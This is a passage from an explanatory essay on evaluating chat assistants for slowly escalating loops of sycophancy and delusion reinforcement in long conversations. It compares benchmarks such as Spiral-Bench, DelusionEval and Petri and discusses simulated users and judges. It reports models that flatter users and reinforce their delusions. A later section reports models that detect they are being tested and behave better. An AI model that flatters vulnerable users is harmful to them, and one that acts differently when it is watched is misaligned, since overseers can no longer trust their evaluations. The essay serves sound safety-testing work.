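The last figure is impossible on a 100-point scale, so a real conversation would level off before reaching it. The loop with a gain of 1.10 is easy to find because it multiplies the disturbance by 1.6 in 5 turns and would multiply it by 17 in 30. The slower loop multiplies it by only 1.10 in 5 turns and 1.8 in 30. At that rate, the disturbance takes about 35 turns to double, and a user who returns to the same conversation every evening could reach that within a week.

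Random variation makes the slow loop even harder to detect in a short test. If individual scores typically vary by 5 points, a tester needs about 200 pairs of conversations to distinguish 11.0 from 10 after 5 turns, but only four pairs to distinguish 18.1 from 10 after 30 turns. The short test would need about 2,000 replies and the long one about 240. The actual saving is smaller, because conversations diverge more as they continue and long transcripts cost more to process, but running a few long conversations is still the better way to look for slow growth.

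Testers can measure the gain over ten turns and use it to calculate the excess at later turns only if the gain stays the same. In the founder's example, the excess at turn 30 is about 40 points because the assistant changes from critic to co-author after the tenth turn. A tester who extended the trend of the founder's first ten turns would predict an excess of about 2 points.

Measuring the first ten turns more precisely wouldn't improve the prediction, because those turns contain no information about the co-author. The F-14's testers had the same problem 5 feet from the basket.

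### Tests that developers and researchers use now

Many mental-health tests examine one reply at a time. Aquilina and colleagues note that earlier work largely measured general therapeutic quality or crisis detection in a single turn. Several newer tests use longer conversations, but the user can react to the assistant in only some of them.

Testers can simulate a user over many turns, as Sam Paech's 2025 benchmark Spiral-Bench does. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* explains that the open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 scores every reply for nine behaviours, including pushback, escalation and delusion reinforcement.

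*The Psychogenic Machine* used scripted user messages to test eight models on 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, for a total of 1,536 turns. The script makes the comparison between models fair because each receives the same messages, but it also prevents a loop from forming.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for a wider range of bad behaviour. An "auditor" model reads a short scenario description, improvises a conversation with the model under test, and passes the transcript to a judge. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 181 of these scenarios. Two auditors each ran every scenario once with each tested model, and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model.

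| Test | Length | User | Scoring | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral-Bench | 20 turns | Reacts; a trusting "seeker" | Every reply, by GPT-5 | In 2025, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86; DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4 |
| psychosis-bench (*The Psychogenic Machine*) | 12 turns | Follows a script | By a language model | Models intervened in about a third of the turns that called for it |
| DelusionEval | Usually up to 20 messages | Real messages, replayed | Every reply, by GPT-5.1 | Delusional behaviour ranged from 11.2% (GPT-5.4-mini) to 70.0% (Grok 4.20 without reasoning) |
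| Petri 2.0 | Set by the tester | Reacts; improvises from a scenario | Whole transcript, by three models | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall |

The scores aren't comparable across rows, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The Decoder reported the Spiral-Bench scores when the benchmark launched.

Other tests fill some of the gaps. SYCON-Bench (2025) counts how many turns of pressure it takes to change a model's position, and how often the position changes. Moore and colleagues mention a blog post in which Tim Hua tested leading models on simulated users with psychosis. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes simulated teenagers and adults who pursue a hidden aim over many turns and make realistic typing mistakes.

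Developers have started using similar tests. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health in which a model checks whether a reply breaks the company's rules. The published contents list for the safety report on its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 includes a section titled "Dynamic Mental Health Benchmarks with Adversarial User Simulations".

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in tests over several turns, and reports a similar result for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These comparisons show that a new model isn't obviously worse than the last one, but not whether either is stable, because two models can have the same average score while one gets better during a conversation and the other gets worse.

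In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used Spiral-Bench's simulated user in 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the ChatGPT app, both models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. A user whose condition worsens during the conversation needs suggestions that become more frequent, as GPT-5's did.

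Spiral-Bench and Petri could supply much of the five-part test because both already have users who react, but they would also need the dial, the planted disturbance and the undisturbed twin. An example in Petri's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, sets a limit of 20 turns, and a tester looking for slow loops should raise that limit. The example also stops the auditor from rolling a conversation back, and a loop test should do the same. An auditor that rewinds after a dull reply and tries another message will find more bad behaviour, but it no longer follows the natural course of one conversation.

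### Testing the app people use

Researchers usually test models through the programming interface (API) because they can automate those tests. The chat app adds its own instructions, filters and routing, so its replies may differ from the API's. To measure the difference, research assistants working with Kirgis and colleagues copied messages into ChatGPT by hand.

GPT-4o's negative behaviour was nearly twice as strong through the API as in the app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved slightly worse in the app. So testers can't use one standard correction to estimate app behaviour from API results.

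The app also changes modes in ways that matter for loops. Kirgis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test OpenAI's safety router automatically at scale. They also used temporary chats, which left out memory. A company can solve both problems by giving outside testers access, through a programming interface, to the complete app with its router and memory.

### Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

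Aviation has long depended on simulators for tests too dangerous to do in the air. But Pavel, Jump and colleagues (2015), in *Practises to identify and prevent adverse aircraft-and-rotorcraft-pilot couplings*, acknowledge that simulator tests have missed problems that appeared only in flight. They argue that simulators can still reveal many of these problems if the tasks are demanding and the motion and visuals are good enough. The National Research Council adds that it is hard to make a pilot on the ground feel urgency.

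A language model simulating a user has nothing at stake, so it may write that it is desperate without behaving like a desperate person. In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the simulated user kept chatting with GPT-5 while saying they had called a crisis line, then that they were in an ambulance, then that they had arrived at the hospital. GPT-5 responded positively.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people more systematically. In the study, 451 people acted as customers who wanted to change a flight or return an order, and 31 simulated users were given the same 165 tasks. On a scale of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

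The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at the start and rarely seemed unsure, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, and the four models trained specifically for simulation or human-like behaviour did no better than the best general ones.

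For the founder, these faults could bias a test in either direction. A cooperative simulated user may accept every compliment and make a loop look stronger than it is. But if the simulated user never gets frustrated, the test could miss an argument in which the assistant's apologies make the user angrier. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that, compared with human users in the United States, simulated users made assistants look less successful on the hardest customer-service tasks and more successful on moderately difficult ones.

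Testers can't correct for simulation error by subtracting a fixed amount, so it is safer to use several quite different simulated users, including one who argues, one who gets bored and leaves, and one who forms beliefs about the assistant itself. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* notes that the AI often becomes the object of a delusion, as when a user is convinced that it is sentient. A test about business ideas would miss this.

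Testers could also check a simulated user against real logs. With the users' consent, they could give it the first 40 messages of a real conversation and ask it to write the next one. Comparing many of these messages with what the people wrote would show whether the simulated user reacts too strongly or too weakly to praise. The logs should include ordinary conversations as well as harmful ones, because a simulated user fitted only to the 19 people with delusions would make almost any assistant look dangerous.

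### Judges that drift too

Human graders can disagree with each other. The scores that Kirgis and colleagues' two graders gave to individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each grader agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other.

A judge that consistently scores too high does little harm in a test that compares twin conversations, because adding 5 points to every reply leaves the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed conversations the same. A judge whose standards change during the conversation is a bigger problem. If it reads the whole transcript, 30 turns of friendly conversation may make the next flattering reply seem normal, and the test will then underestimate how much the difference grows.

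To check for this, testers can have the judge score some replies out of order and without the earlier conversation. This won't work for a reply such as "Yes, go ahead", which makes no sense on its own. The question about the £40 avoids much of the difficulty because its answer can be judged against the same list of facts every time. People should also score a sample from the beginning, middle and end of the conversations, since a judge that is accurate on average may still be wrong at the end.

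### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual. If it detects the test at turn 15, the tester will see the escalation stop and may conclude that the loop is stable.

Anthropic tried to make Petri's conversations more realistic by rewriting the scenarios and adding a filter that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. This measure misses models that recognise the test without saying so. The changes also hid some temptations so well that models didn't find them, which partly explains the drop in one kind of bad behaviour.

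Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor the instructions, tools and code from real deployments. Their score for how well test transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating on programming tasks didn't change significantly, which suggests that an unrealistic test isn't always misleading. But programming differs from an emotional conversation. In its announcement of Petri 3.0, Anthropic describes an add-on called Dish that runs tests inside the same software as the real product.

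Replayed logs should be more convincing, since real people wrote them, but they can still contain clues that the chat is a test. *DelusionEval* replaced people's names with invented full names, some with professional titles, and these look odd in a casual chat.

### When the dangerous case is rare

If a model completes all 30 of Spiral-Bench's conversations without a severe spiral, its true rate of severe spirals in such conversations could still be almost 10%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for no failures in 30 independent tries. If one conversation in 10,000 spirals, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one spiral.

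Few outside researchers can afford to run 30,000 conversations of 100 turns each. Instead of waiting for a rare user to appear by chance, a tester can use the dial to make the simulated user more responsive until the conversation escalates, and record the setting. Testers can then use logs from real users to estimate how many people are more responsive than that. Either the recorded setting or the estimate may be wrong, but a tester can check them separately.

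The National Research Council likewise says that a failed test can be a warning, but a pass clears an aircraft only of the limited set of problems that the test covers. In 1997 engineers had no general test criteria for oscillations caused by a change of mode.

Some loops will therefore appear only after release. Jones and colleagues tested a method for detecting oscillations during flight that combines how aggressively the pilot moves the controls with how far the aircraft's response lags behind. Developers could watch long conversations for a similar combination, such as a user who keeps growing more certain while the assistant stops objecting. Neither sign means much alone, since people often become more certain for good reasons.

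Testers also have to repeat their work whenever the assistant changes. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's chat model with Spiral-Bench's results from August. The model had the same name in the API both times, but its negative behaviours outweighed its positive ones by about ten to one in August, and by October the ratio had reversed.
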